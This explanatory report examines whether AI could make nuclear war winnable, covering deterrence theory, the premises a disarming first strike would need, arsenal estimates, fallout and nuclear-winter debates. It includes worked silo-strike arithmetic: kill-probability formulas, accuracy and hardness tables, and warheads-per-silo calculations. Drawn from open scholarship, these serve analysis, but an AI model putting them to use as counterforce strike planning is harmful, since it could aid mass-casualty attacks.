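# Could artificial intelligence make nuclear war winnable, and how likely is that outcome?

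## What it would mean to win a nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends mainly on a state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker finds unacceptable. When two rivals both have this ability, attacking first is suicidal for either of them. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe it as a condition that the Cold War superpowers tolerated and hoped to escape. Ronald Reagan called on scientists to build a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union developed an elaborate civil defence programme, but neither superpower escaped MAD.

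Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether a nuclear war can be won. Missile submarines and missile trucks, which allow a state to retaliate after a first strike, survive because the enemy doesn't know where they are. If software could analyze enough sensor data to find them, break into the networks that carry the order to fire, or help engineers build interceptors cheaply, one state might be able to strike first and tolerate the consequences.

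Strategists' terms for such an attack predate AI. A counterforce strike targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, not cities. If it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate meaningfully, it is a disarming first strike (a "splendid" first strike, in older jargon). A state has nuclear primacy if it could disarm its rivals this way and they could not do the same to it. The obstacle to primacy is survivability, the likelihood that a weapon, or a useful part of a force, can still fire after an attack.

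### Winning, and four things that resemble it

In this report, a nuclear war is winnable if a state could fight one, suffer no more harm than its leaders would accept, and then dictate terms. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a scenario in which a first strike ends the conflict within hours, because the defender has nothing left to retaliate with and the attacker still has warheads in reserve. This standard is demanding, and people often substitute a weaker one.

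Saying that a country could survive a nuclear war is a weaker claim than saying it could win one. Soviet civil defence rested on some hope of survival. A country that lost its largest cities but kept its government, its army and most of its territory would have survived, but few people would call that a victory.

Winning could also mean reducing enemy retaliation without eliminating it, which is usually called damage limitation. Suppose a counterforce strike cut the number of warheads arriving on the attacker's soil from 500 to 100. That would save many lives, and a planner who thought war was coming anyway would have good reason to want it. But starting the war still wouldn't be sensible, because a hundred warheads would still be a catastrophe.

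A counterforce capability can also be useful as a threat, whether or not it would work. Geist and Lohn argue that a state can extract concessions in a crisis without firing anything, as long as its adversaries fear it may have the capability. A convincing bluff has the same effect. So evidence that governments want these systems, or that rivals fear them, is weak evidence that the systems could win a war.

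Finally, AI might make nuclear war more likely to start by accident. In 1983 a fault in the Soviet early-warning system produced a false report of an American attack, and new software could add errors of its own. Such errors could make war more likely, but it would still be a disaster for everyone in it. Geist and Lohn write that AI could "make nuclear war winnable" only in an extreme case, but that it could undermine stability much more easily, since doubt about whether retaliation would follow is enough.

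### What an attacker would have to defeat

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the United States and Russia held about 83 per cent of those stockpiled warheads.

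For a disarming strike, where the weapons are based matters more than how many there are. The American figures in the table come from that chapter. The split between silos and mobile launchers for Russia and China comes from adding up entries in the tables of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), compiled by the same team at the Federation of American Scientists. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and an SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles.

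| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| SSBNs (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads in the stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |

All of these are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia had declared their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

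Each kind of basing protects weapons differently. A silo is a hardened hole in the ground at a known location, and its missile can launch within minutes of an order. An SSBN survives by hiding in the ocean. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding on land. Bombers can escape by taking off, but on an ordinary day they are the easiest part of the force to destroy. Russia has only two strategic bomber bases and does not normally keep nuclear weapons on the aircraft. Ukrainian drones are thought to have destroyed seven of its Tu-95 bombers in June 2025.

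Of the 343 silos in China's column, 320 are for a newer solid-fuelled missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists table lists only about 150 warheads for them so far, roughly half of what they will eventually hold. China also has some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. Perhaps a third of those launchers have a nuclear role, and they threaten American bases and allies in Asia more than American cities. China stores the great majority of its warheads away from its missiles, while Russia and the United States own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda believe are on high alert. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face a very different Chinese force than an attack after a month of crisis.

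Submarines also differ in how many warheads they carry. An American SSBN can carry 20 missiles, usually with four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in total. Russia's newer Borei class has 16 missiles, which probably carry four warheads each, or 64 in total. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker that missed a single submarine would be exposed to retaliation from any of these countries, but would face far more warheads from an American submarine than from a Chinese one.

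The other six arsenals are far smaller. Britain has 225 warheads and depends entirely on four ballistic missile submarines, with one at sea at a time carrying about 40 warheads. France has 290 warheads, four ballistic missile submarines and about 50 aircraft. India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea perhaps 60.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

There are broadly three points at which an attacker can prevent retaliation for a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described them on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

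The attacker can destroy the enemy's weapons before they launch, which requires knowing the position of every silo, submarine and mobile launcher. It can stop the order to fire by disabling the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, help leaders decide whether to fire, and carry the order. Or it can intercept the missiles in flight, with defences strong enough that the enemy's threat to retaliate is no longer credible.

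A serious plan of attack would use all three, with each catching what the others missed, so it is misleading to ask whether any single technology "ends deterrence".

### The argument in eight premises

Spelled out, the claim that AI could make nuclear war winnable needs all of this to be true of some attacker and some defender:

1. With AI, the attacker could destroy the defender's fixed weapons, above all missiles in silos, before they launch.
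2. It could find the defender's missile submarines.
3. It could find the defender's mobile launchers.
4. It could disrupt the defender's command system for long enough to matter.
5. It could intercept the missiles that survive.
6. The harm that remained would be acceptable to the attacker.
7. The attacker could know all of this in advance.
8. It could all happen before the defender adapted.

Pimpale has a similar list of six requirements. Five correspond closely to the first five premises, with launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land) in place of command. The sixth is that the attacker must overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion that has helped to keep leaders from using these weapons. The eight premises leave out the taboo because they cover only whether a nuclear war could be won. The taboo is a real obstacle to nuclear war, but it affects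 whether a leader would be willing to start one.

They are not eight independent hurdles of equal height, because some can partly stand in for others. A little arithmetic shows how. Let N be the number of warheads the defender could fire if nobody interfered. Let k be the fraction the attacker destroys, c the fraction of the survivors whose crews never receive a usable order, and d the fraction of the launched warheads that defences stop. Then:

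warheads arriving = N × (1 − k) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

The attacker needs this number to be no higher than the most it will accept. If N is 1,796, the Russian figure from the table, and every order to fire gets through, an attack that destroys 95 per cent of the force leaves about 90 warheads on their way. If defences then stop nine in ten of those, about 9 arrive. With no defences, the attacker would have to destroy 99.5 per cent of the force to get the same result. These percentages are made up, and real forces don't fail so evenly. But as Pimpale also points out, the stronger the missile defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be.

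This trade has limits, because Premises 1, 2 and 3 concern different weapons and cannot stand in for one another. Of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, roughly 892 are on land-based missiles, 704 are on submarines and 200 are at bomber bases. An attacker could destroy every silo, mobile launcher and airfield and still face the submarines at sea. A single missed Borei submarine, with its 64 warheads, would account for most of the 90 surviving warheads in the example. Only interception and the disruption of command work against the whole force, so only they can make up for failure elsewhere.

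Disrupting command is also a weaker substitute than the formula implies. A crew cut off from command today may receive its orders tomorrow and still have missiles to launch. The disruption helps the attacker only if it lasts until the attacker has found and destroyed those weapons, or until the war has ended on the attacker's terms. Disruption could help most against silos. A defender that launches on warning can empty its silos before the attacking warheads land, so the attacker must either strike very quickly or disrupt the warning and the decision that follows it.

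The premises an attacker needs also depend on the defender's forces. The United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers, so premise 3 does not apply to an attack on any of them. Success against Britain would depend almost entirely on finding one submarine.

The last three premises have no substitutes. Premise 6 sets the most harm the attacker would accept. Scholars disagree widely about this limit, and some put it near zero while others put it much higher. An attacker that tolerates more harm can use a less perfect strike, but it must still be able to keep the harm within its limit. Premise 7 matters because a strike that would succeed is no use to a leader who cannot tell that it would. Premise 8 matters because N, k, c and d describe a particular moment. A defender with a few years' notice can build more launchers, move them more often or change how it sends orders, and the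 attacker then has to start again with worse figures.

### Where the question came from

The word "winnable" entered the discussion of AI largely through Geist and Lohn's study, published in April 2018 by RAND, an American research organisation. The study drew on three workshops in May and June 2017 that looked ahead to 2040. In Santa Monica, 16 participants worked through imagined futures, including one in which the New START treaty collapsed and another in which China expanded its arsenal to match those of the United States and Russia. The treaty has since lapsed. China is still far from parity, but in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) say they believe its arsenal is the fastest-growing of the nine nuclear-armed states. In San Francisco, 19 people considered the central question of whether AI could track and target retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of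 nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent machine-learning researcher, who thought defenders would always be able to fool the trackers because most learning systems are vulnerable to inputs designed to deceive them. In Arlington, 15 participants, including Army and State Department officials, considered how to thwart such a system and suggested targeting its sensors and communications network instead of the AI itself.

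The participants agreed that AI had significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040, but could not agree on how. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought a tracking system would be dangerous even if it only looked effective. "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an enemy could trick or corrupt the software, since such interference might either strengthen or weaken stability. Geist and Lohn mostly set superintelligence aside, on the grounds that machines far beyond human ability would either save or destroy humanity and make nuclear strategy a side issue.

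The debate of 2025 and 2026 has been about that exclusion. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, March 2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would break the framework that had kept the superpowers from war. Goldstein and Salib argue, in a piece LawAI also carries, that if AGI does not break this framework, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, and if it does, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes two other positions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike, while Geist has come to think that AI may help the side that hides, by making battlefield deception more effective. Pimpale's case, from June 2026, rests on AI making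 military engineering cheap. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, in their 2026 interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* grants that every earlier advance in weapons came slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces in time, but predicts that the next will come too fast. The nuclear scholars tend to expect rivals to keep countering new weapons as they have in the past.

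## How much retaliation an attacker could accept

Premise 6, that the harm left over after a first strike would be acceptable to the attacker, sets the standard for the premises about finding and destroying weapons. It depends on what counts as "unacceptable damage", which is harm so great that a leader who expected it would not attack, whatever the attack might gain. The term describes a leader's judgement, so no fixed number of deaths corresponds to it. As Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out, it is fairly easy to name levels of damage that would put any government off. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, learned in 1963 that the United States and the Soviet Union would each suffer tens of millions of deaths whichever of them struck first, according to von Hippel (2023), in *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*

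It is hardest to judge whether an attacker would accept retaliation when only a few warheads would get through. Von Hippel estimates that one 200-kiloton warhead, about the American average, would kill more than a quarter of a million civilians and seriously injure another million if it exploded in the air above the headquarters of Russia's General Staff in central Moscow. Few cities are as dense as central Moscow, but if fifteen retaliating warheads each killed even a third as many people, well over a million would die. A leader who expected that much retaliation would have to believe that the gains from attacking justified those deaths.

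### Two cities or twenty

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) divides deterrence theorists into optimists and pessimists. The optimists, who include McGeorge Bundy and Kenneth Waltz, think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation against a couple of cities is enough to stop most rational leaders. On this view, a state needs only a small force that can hit back, and has little to gain from aiming at its enemy's weapons. This policy is usually called minimum deterrence.

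The best argument that a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is that almost nothing a state could win in a war is worth its capital city, so a leader can be deterred by retaliation that is possible but unlikely. The historical evidence for this is weak. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that stronger powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals and that none of those crises ended in one, but attributes this mostly to conventional deterrence, with some help from alliances, norms and geography.

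Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work even in the worst case, against an enraged or desperate enemy, and that retaliation should therefore be both assured and very large. Press observes that nearly all governments take this view of their own forces. China was the exception for years but now takes the same view. An optimist can answer that this shows how large a safety margin defenders want, not how much damage an attacker would accept. That seems right, so the size of existing arsenals is weak evidence about premise 6.

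The case for damage limitation starts from a different situation, in which a war is already under way. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that the leader of a weaker nuclear state who is losing a conventional war to the United States can typically expect prison or death. Using a nuclear weapon to force a stalemate may then look like the least bad choice. An American president who believed such an attack was coming would no longer have the option of peace, and might have to choose between losing two cities and losing twenty. Saving the people in the other eighteen is a very good reason to want counterforce weapons.

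Advocates of minimum deterrence reply that these weapons make war more likely, because an enemy who fears losing its arsenal has reason to build more and to fire sooner. Lieber and Press partly concede this in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief, accepting that better counterforce may set off arms races and lead rivals to deploy their weapons in more dangerous ways. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, answers in its *Proceedings November 2023* that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization, so American targeting policy can hardly be the cause. Fetter and Glaser take a middle position in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005). They think planning for damage limitation against a small nuclear force might be worth the dangers under narrow conditions, but that the United States must not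 rely on it to support a more assertive foreign policy.

Much of this dispute comes down to how quickly harm rises with the number of warheads. Suppose the enemy has 300 warheads and a first strike would leave it with 15. Let p be the probability that the enemy will fire all 300 if the attacker waits. Then striking first does less expected harm when:

harm from 15 warheads < p × harm from 300 warheads

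If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads, this is true whenever p is above 5 per cent. If the first 15 warheads, aimed at the biggest cities, do 80 per cent of the harm that 300 would do, p has to be above 80 per cent. Minimum deterrence assumes that the first few warheads do most of the harm that matters. That is probably an exaggeration if only lives count, but it is much more plausible if what matters is the harm that would deter a government from starting a war.

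For a nuclear war to be winnable, the attacker must not only limit the damage but also prefer the outcome to having left alone an enemy that was not about to fire. An attacker would probably accept little retaliation on those terms. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that a single escaped submarine, which could carry as many as 200 warheads, would probably rule out any meaningful victory. Pimpale leaves the limit open in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument introduced earlier. Pimpale writes that a great deal depends on whether the attacker could tolerate the destruction of "a city or two", which authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing to accept.

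### From kill rates to survivors

Suppose the defender has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average 15 would survive, and the number would usually fall between 8 and 22. The probability that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 300, or about one in five million.

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300 weapons, the attacker needs a kill rate r for which r³⁰⁰ = 0.9. That rate is about 99.965 per cent, or one miss in every 2,850 attempts. An attacker that can accept some surviving weapons has a much easier task, as the table shows for the same force.

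| Most survivors the attacker would accept | Kill rate needed for a 90% chance of staying within that limit | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.965% | about 1 in 2,850 |
| 2 | 99.63% | about 1 in 270 |
| 10 | 97.65% | about 1 in 43 |
| 20 | 94.8% | about 1 in 19 |

The allowed miss rate is almost 150 times higher in the last row than in the first, so the value of an engineering advance depends heavily on how many surviving weapons a leader would accept. Raising the kill rate from 90 to 95 per cent does not help a leader who would accept none. For a leader who would accept twenty, it raises the chance of success from about 3 per cent to about 92 per cent.

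All of these figures assume that missing one weapon has no bearing on whether the attacker misses the next, but in a real strike the outcomes would not be independent. In an extreme case, the whole plan might rest on one assumption that has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The average number of survivors would still be 15, but the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 weapons and facing no retaliation, and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none and facing retaliation from all of them.

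Submarines produce a milder version of the same effect, because all the warheads on one boat survive or sink together. If the 300 warheads were on three submarines with 100 each, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each boat, the average number of surviving warheads would again be 15. There would be an 86 per cent chance that none survived and a 14 per cent chance that at least 100 did.

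More realistically, an attacker may be very effective against most of the force but wrong about part of it. Suppose the kill rate is 99.965 per cent for each weapon when the intelligence is sound, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has misunderstood how the defender hides one class of 30 weapons and would therefore miss them all. The chance that nothing survives falls from 90 per cent to about 85. More accurate missiles could not raise it above 95 per cent, and a second warhead for each target wouldn't help if it went to the same wrong place. To get past that limit, the attacker would have to find out whether its assumption about how those 30 weapons are hidden is true.

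### Fallout from a strike on silos

Suppose the strike works and nothing comes back. The attacker could still suffer from its own explosions, through fallout and through smoke.

Fallout is worst when warheads explode close to the ground, which is how planners have traditionally intended to attack silos. The fireball sucks up soil and mixes it with radioactive debris. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* describes how the mixture forms a cloud miles high within about ten minutes and is carried off by the wind. Studies from 1976 and 1988 found that the particles could travel hundreds of miles.

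According to Scientific American's *Devastating potential impact on US population of an attack* (2023), newer modelling of a strike on the American silos suggests that one to two million people would die of acute radiation exposure and another 300 million would be at risk of lethal fallout. The 300 million figure counts people whom the fallout might reach, depending on the weather, and is not a forecast of deaths. The modellers assumed an 800-kiloton warhead on each of 450 silos and used weather records from 2021 (Nature World News, 2023). In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) looked at China's three new silo fields, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. They write that American plans call for one or two warheads per silo.

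These would be enormous crimes, but most of the victims would live in the country under attack. Others would live in neighboring countries, since fallout from the American silos could reach northern Mexico and populous parts of Canada. Fallout therefore counts against premise 6 mainly to the extent that the attacker's leaders care about foreign civilians or have allies downwind.

### Soot and cooling

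Smoke threatens the attacker more directly because it would spread beyond the victim's territory. Burning cities produce black soot. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, and sunlight warms it and lifts it higher. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail. Scientists who modelled this in the early 1980s called it nuclear winter.

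Carl Sagan, who belonged to the group that introduced the idea, concluded that even if the United States destroyed the Soviet bloc and suffered little retaliation, the smoke from the burning cities could threaten its own survival. Researchers now call this "self-assured destruction" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Later work found that a war between the United States and Russia, even with their smaller modern arsenals, could cool the planet as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. An opinion piece on Common Dreams cites an August 2022 study that forecast five billion deaths from such a war. If a disarming strike had effects like these, premise 6 would be false for every attacker, no matter how good its AI was.

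Scientists disagree about whether the soot would get high enough. Ross describes a split between researchers at universities and civilian agencies, who expect severe cooling, and researchers at the American weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, who don't. Both sides largely accept that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth. They differ over the steps before that:

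- how much there is to burn in a modern city, and how much of it burns once the blast has turned buildings into rubble
- whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air strong enough to carry smoke into the stratosphere
- how much of the smoke is black carbon, which absorbs sunlight
- how much of it rain washes out on the way up

Ross attributes much of the disagreement to institutional interests, since the laboratories design weapons that would be suicidal to use if the theory is right. That is a fair reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

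Congress requested the independent review that the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling and did not consider fallout. It set out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies, and that the steps involving fire are among the least understood. It mostly avoided saying which group of modellers was more credible. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

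For a disarming strike, the choice of targets may matter more than any of this. The National Academies committee called for new scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, and noted that most studies of the ocean's response had assumed attacks on fuel-rich population centres. A silo in open country has much less around it to burn. *The future of nuclear arms control*, a forum post, argues that rural land usually holds too little fuel for firestorms, so strikes on remote silos and mobile launchers probably wouldn't wreck the climate. A forum post is weak evidence, but its argument fits the committee's account of how firestorms form.

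An attacker that also used nuclear weapons against the enemy's command system would burn cities, which makes nuclear winter a serious objection to such a strike. Von Hippel cites a 2001 attempt by independent researchers to reconstruct the American war plan, which identified 362 leadership and communications targets in Russia, 87 of them in Moscow. The objection is much weaker if the strike leaves urban command posts alone, but the attacker would then need another way to stop the enemy's commanders from sending orders, such as a cyberattack.

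### The claim that a strike could kill only tens of thousands

Pimpale argues, based on work by Lieber and Press, that a modern counterforce strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The reasoning is that a more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion. A small enough explosion can go off close enough to wreck the silo but high enough to avoid sucking up soil, so it produces little fallout. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that such targeting would produce "virtually no" fallout. In a later policy brief, they wrote more cautiously that accuracy allows low-yield weapons "in some cases".

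In the 1970s an American defence secretary gave Congress a similar estimate, saying that a strike on the country's missile silos would kill 15,000 to 25,000 people, as von Hippel recalls in Scientific American's *What Would It Mean to 'Absorb' a Nuclear Attack?* A few years later *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the deaths at 1 to 10 per cent of the population, or roughly 2 to 22 million people. The low figure assumed two 550-kiloton airbursts over each silo, and the high one two 3-megaton explosions at ground level. Those warheads were far bigger than the ones Pimpale has in mind, so the study doesn't refute the new claim, but it does show that keeping deaths low would require smaller yields as well as airbursts.

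A low yield only works if the attacker knows exactly where the target is. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, so cutting a warhead from 300 kilotons to 0.3 makes the radius ten times smaller and the area a hundred times smaller. That is enough for a silo, which can't move, but it is a serious handicap against a missile truck that has driven away since it last appeared in a satellite image. Lieber and Press similarly argue, against critics who think conventional weapons would be enough, that a nuclear weapon's bigger explosion makes up for uncertainty about where a mobile target has gone. The low-casualty strike is therefore easiest to imagine as a surprise attack in peacetime, with the trucks still parked in their garrisons.

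The targets must also be far from people. The 200-kiloton airburst over the General Staff headquarters would alone kill several times more people than Pimpale estimates for the whole strike. Smaller warheads would help, but not enough. Steven Younger, a former weapons designer, proposed that 90 per cent of the targets that still require nuclear weapons could be destroyed with about 10 kilotons each. Von Hippel points out that this is still about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Younger would keep 500-kiloton earth-penetrating weapons for most of the remaining targets, which might include the bunkers under the General Staff.

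Finally, the claim depends on fast, low-yield weapons, and the United States has few of them. Von Hippel reports that more than 98 per cent of the warheads on its long-range ballistic missiles have fixed yields of between 90 and 455 kilotons. The exceptions are about 25 submarine warheads of around 10 kilotons. American bombs and cruise missiles can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons, but they are too slow to destroy missiles that can launch within minutes. Engineers could lower the yield of the other ballistic-missile warheads by replacing the second stage of the explosive with an inert object of the same weight, as they reportedly did for those 25. Unless the United States does this, any strike fast enough to destroy silos by surprise would rely almost entirely on warheads of 90 kilotons or more.

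## Destroying missiles in silos before they can be launched

Premise 1, that an attacker could destroy the defender's fixed weapons before they launch, depends mainly on whether it could destroy missiles in silos. The attacker already knows where the silos are, so it has to explode a warhead close enough to each one while the missile is still inside. Getting close enough used to be the harder part, but it is now fairly easy for the United States, for reasons that mostly have little to do with AI. The bigger obstacle now is striking before the missiles launch.

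### How close a warhead has to land

Analysts measure a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). The weak point is usually the missile, not the concrete. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, explains that the blast moves the ground and the silo with it, so the missile hits the inside of the silo wall. Engineers protect the missile with shock absorbers and a gap around it. American engineers worked on this for years but never got their existing silos past about 2,000 psi.

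Accuracy is usually given as the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of a missile's warheads fall. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys the silo. The standard formula combines the two:

single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the probability is one half, which follows from the definition of CEP. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the probability is about 94 per cent. For a hard target, the lethal radius is roughly:

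lethal radius in metres = 4,540 × (yield in megatons / hardness in psi)^(1/3)

with a correction that adds 2 or 3 per cent. Accuracy therefore counts for much more than explosive power. Halving the CEP helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

Press considers an American Minuteman III missile with a 335-kiloton warhead, aimed at a Russian silo hardened to 3,000 psi. The lethal radius is about 223 metres. In 1985 the missile's CEP was 183 metres, so a single warhead had a 64 per cent chance of destroying the silo. With today's CEP of about 120 metres, the chance is 91 per cent.

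Those figures assume that every warhead arrives and explodes, but some may fail. The American military defines reliability as the probability that a warhead detonates at its designated point, leaving aside enemy action, in a passage quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. If reliability is 85 per cent, one warhead's chance of destroying a silo falls to 55 per cent in 1985 and 77 per cent today. With two warheads per silo, the chances are 79 and 95 per cent respectively.

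Press gives 79 and 96 per cent for two warheads but does not state the missiles' reliability. These figures must allow for some failures, because perfect reliability would give 87 and 99 per cent. The remaining one-point gap would close if today's missiles were about 88 per cent reliable, or if their CEP were closer to 110 metres than 120.

The hardness of Russian silos is a much bigger uncertainty. Snyder puts it at 900 to 1,500 psi. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) says the American military assumes at least 10,000 psi for some silos. The table applies the formula to a 335-kiloton warhead, assuming the warhead works.

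| CEP | 1,500 psi silo | 3,000 psi silo | 10,000 psi silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 m | 81% | 64% | 36% |
| 120 m | 98% | 91% | 65% |
| 60 m | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.5% |

The estimate of silo hardness greatly affects the calculated chance of destroying the silo at a CEP of 183 metres, but hardly affects it at 60 metres. The simple formula slightly overstates that chance for warheads of this size, because hardness ratings assume a one-megaton explosion, whose blast pressure lasts longer. For a 300-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 120 metres against a 2,000 psi silo, Snyder's corrected figure is 92 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent from the simple formula.

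A 95 per cent success rate would still leave six or seven of Russia's 126 silos intact. Sending more warheads could reduce that number, but planners traditionally stopped at two per silo because of "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Press argues that accuracy has largely removed this limit, making complete disarming strikes on large sets of targets possible for the first time since the 1950s. Ludvik reasons that modern warheads may fail but will not miss, so the first warhead either destroys the silo, in which case losing the next one doesn't matter, or fails to explode and leaves the next one unharmed.

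With the same 85 per cent reliability and a CEP of 120 metres, a third warhead per silo would cut the expected number of surviving Russian silos to between one and two. A fourth would give the attacker about a 70 per cent chance of destroying all 126, and would take 504 warheads in total. But at that CEP about 9 per cent of working warheads would explode too far away to destroy a 3,000 psi silo, and those are the explosions that could ruin the next attempt. The argument about fratricide holds only if warheads are more accurate than this, or if something makes up for the misses.

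### Where the improvement came from

The biggest change has been in missiles launched from submarines. In their 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, Lieber and Press estimate that one submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. They credit better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position, since an error in the launch position shifts where the warhead lands.

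Press attributes the broader gains in nuclear accuracy to better gyroscopes and accelerometers, which track a missile's motion, and to techniques such as matching the view below against stored images. American nuclear weapons generally avoid satellite navigation because a nuclear war might disable it, an enemy might fake the signals, and a receiver would give hackers a way into the weapon. Ballistic missiles check their position against the stars.

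A new fuze, the device that decides when the warhead explodes, then raised the kill probability without improving the missile's aim. An explosion will destroy a silo if it happens inside a dome-shaped space above it. A warhead flying slightly too far passes through this dome and lands beyond it, and with the old fuze it exploded there or at a height fixed before launch. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. If the warhead is higher than it should be, it will overshoot, so the fuze sets it off earlier, inside the dome. The Navy also aims slightly beyond the silo so that more errors are overshoots, which the fuze can correct.

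Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the fuze raises a 100-kiloton submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo hardened to 10,000 psi from roughly one half to 86 per cent. Against a 2,000 psi target, the chance is about 99 per cent. The Navy began receiving warheads with the fuze in 2009. About a fifth of American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets before the Navy introduced the fuze, and all of them could by 2017. Targeting each of Russia's present silos with two warheads would take 252 in total.

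Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of this fuze's predecessor, from the early 1980s, as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". It compared the measured altitude with the expected one and adjusted the timing, which is a simple calculation by current standards.

These calculations are for American missiles, and a rival's accuracy is harder to establish. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, used the same kind of formula to argue that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American silos. Snyder notes that this fear turned out to rest on exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles. Calculations about Russia today are uncertain for the same reason. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, simulated Russian strikes left between about 102 and 205 American silo missiles intact, even with no failures and no fratricide. Snyder gives an 800-kiloton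 Russian warhead a 99 per cent chance of destroying an American silo if its CEP is 120 metres, but adds that it is not publicly known whether Russian missiles are that accurate. Different assumptions about accuracy presumably explain much of the difference between Snyder's estimate and the simulation.

Critics of Lieber and Press have mostly accepted the point about silos and disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that the article behind the brief gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable, because it never estimates how far away an enemy could detect one. This objection does not affect the silo figures. The physicist Alvin Saperstein made a similar objection in a 2018 exchange of letters. Lieber and Press replied that American forces had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine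 during the Cold War, and that they doubted submarines would be inherently safe in the future either.

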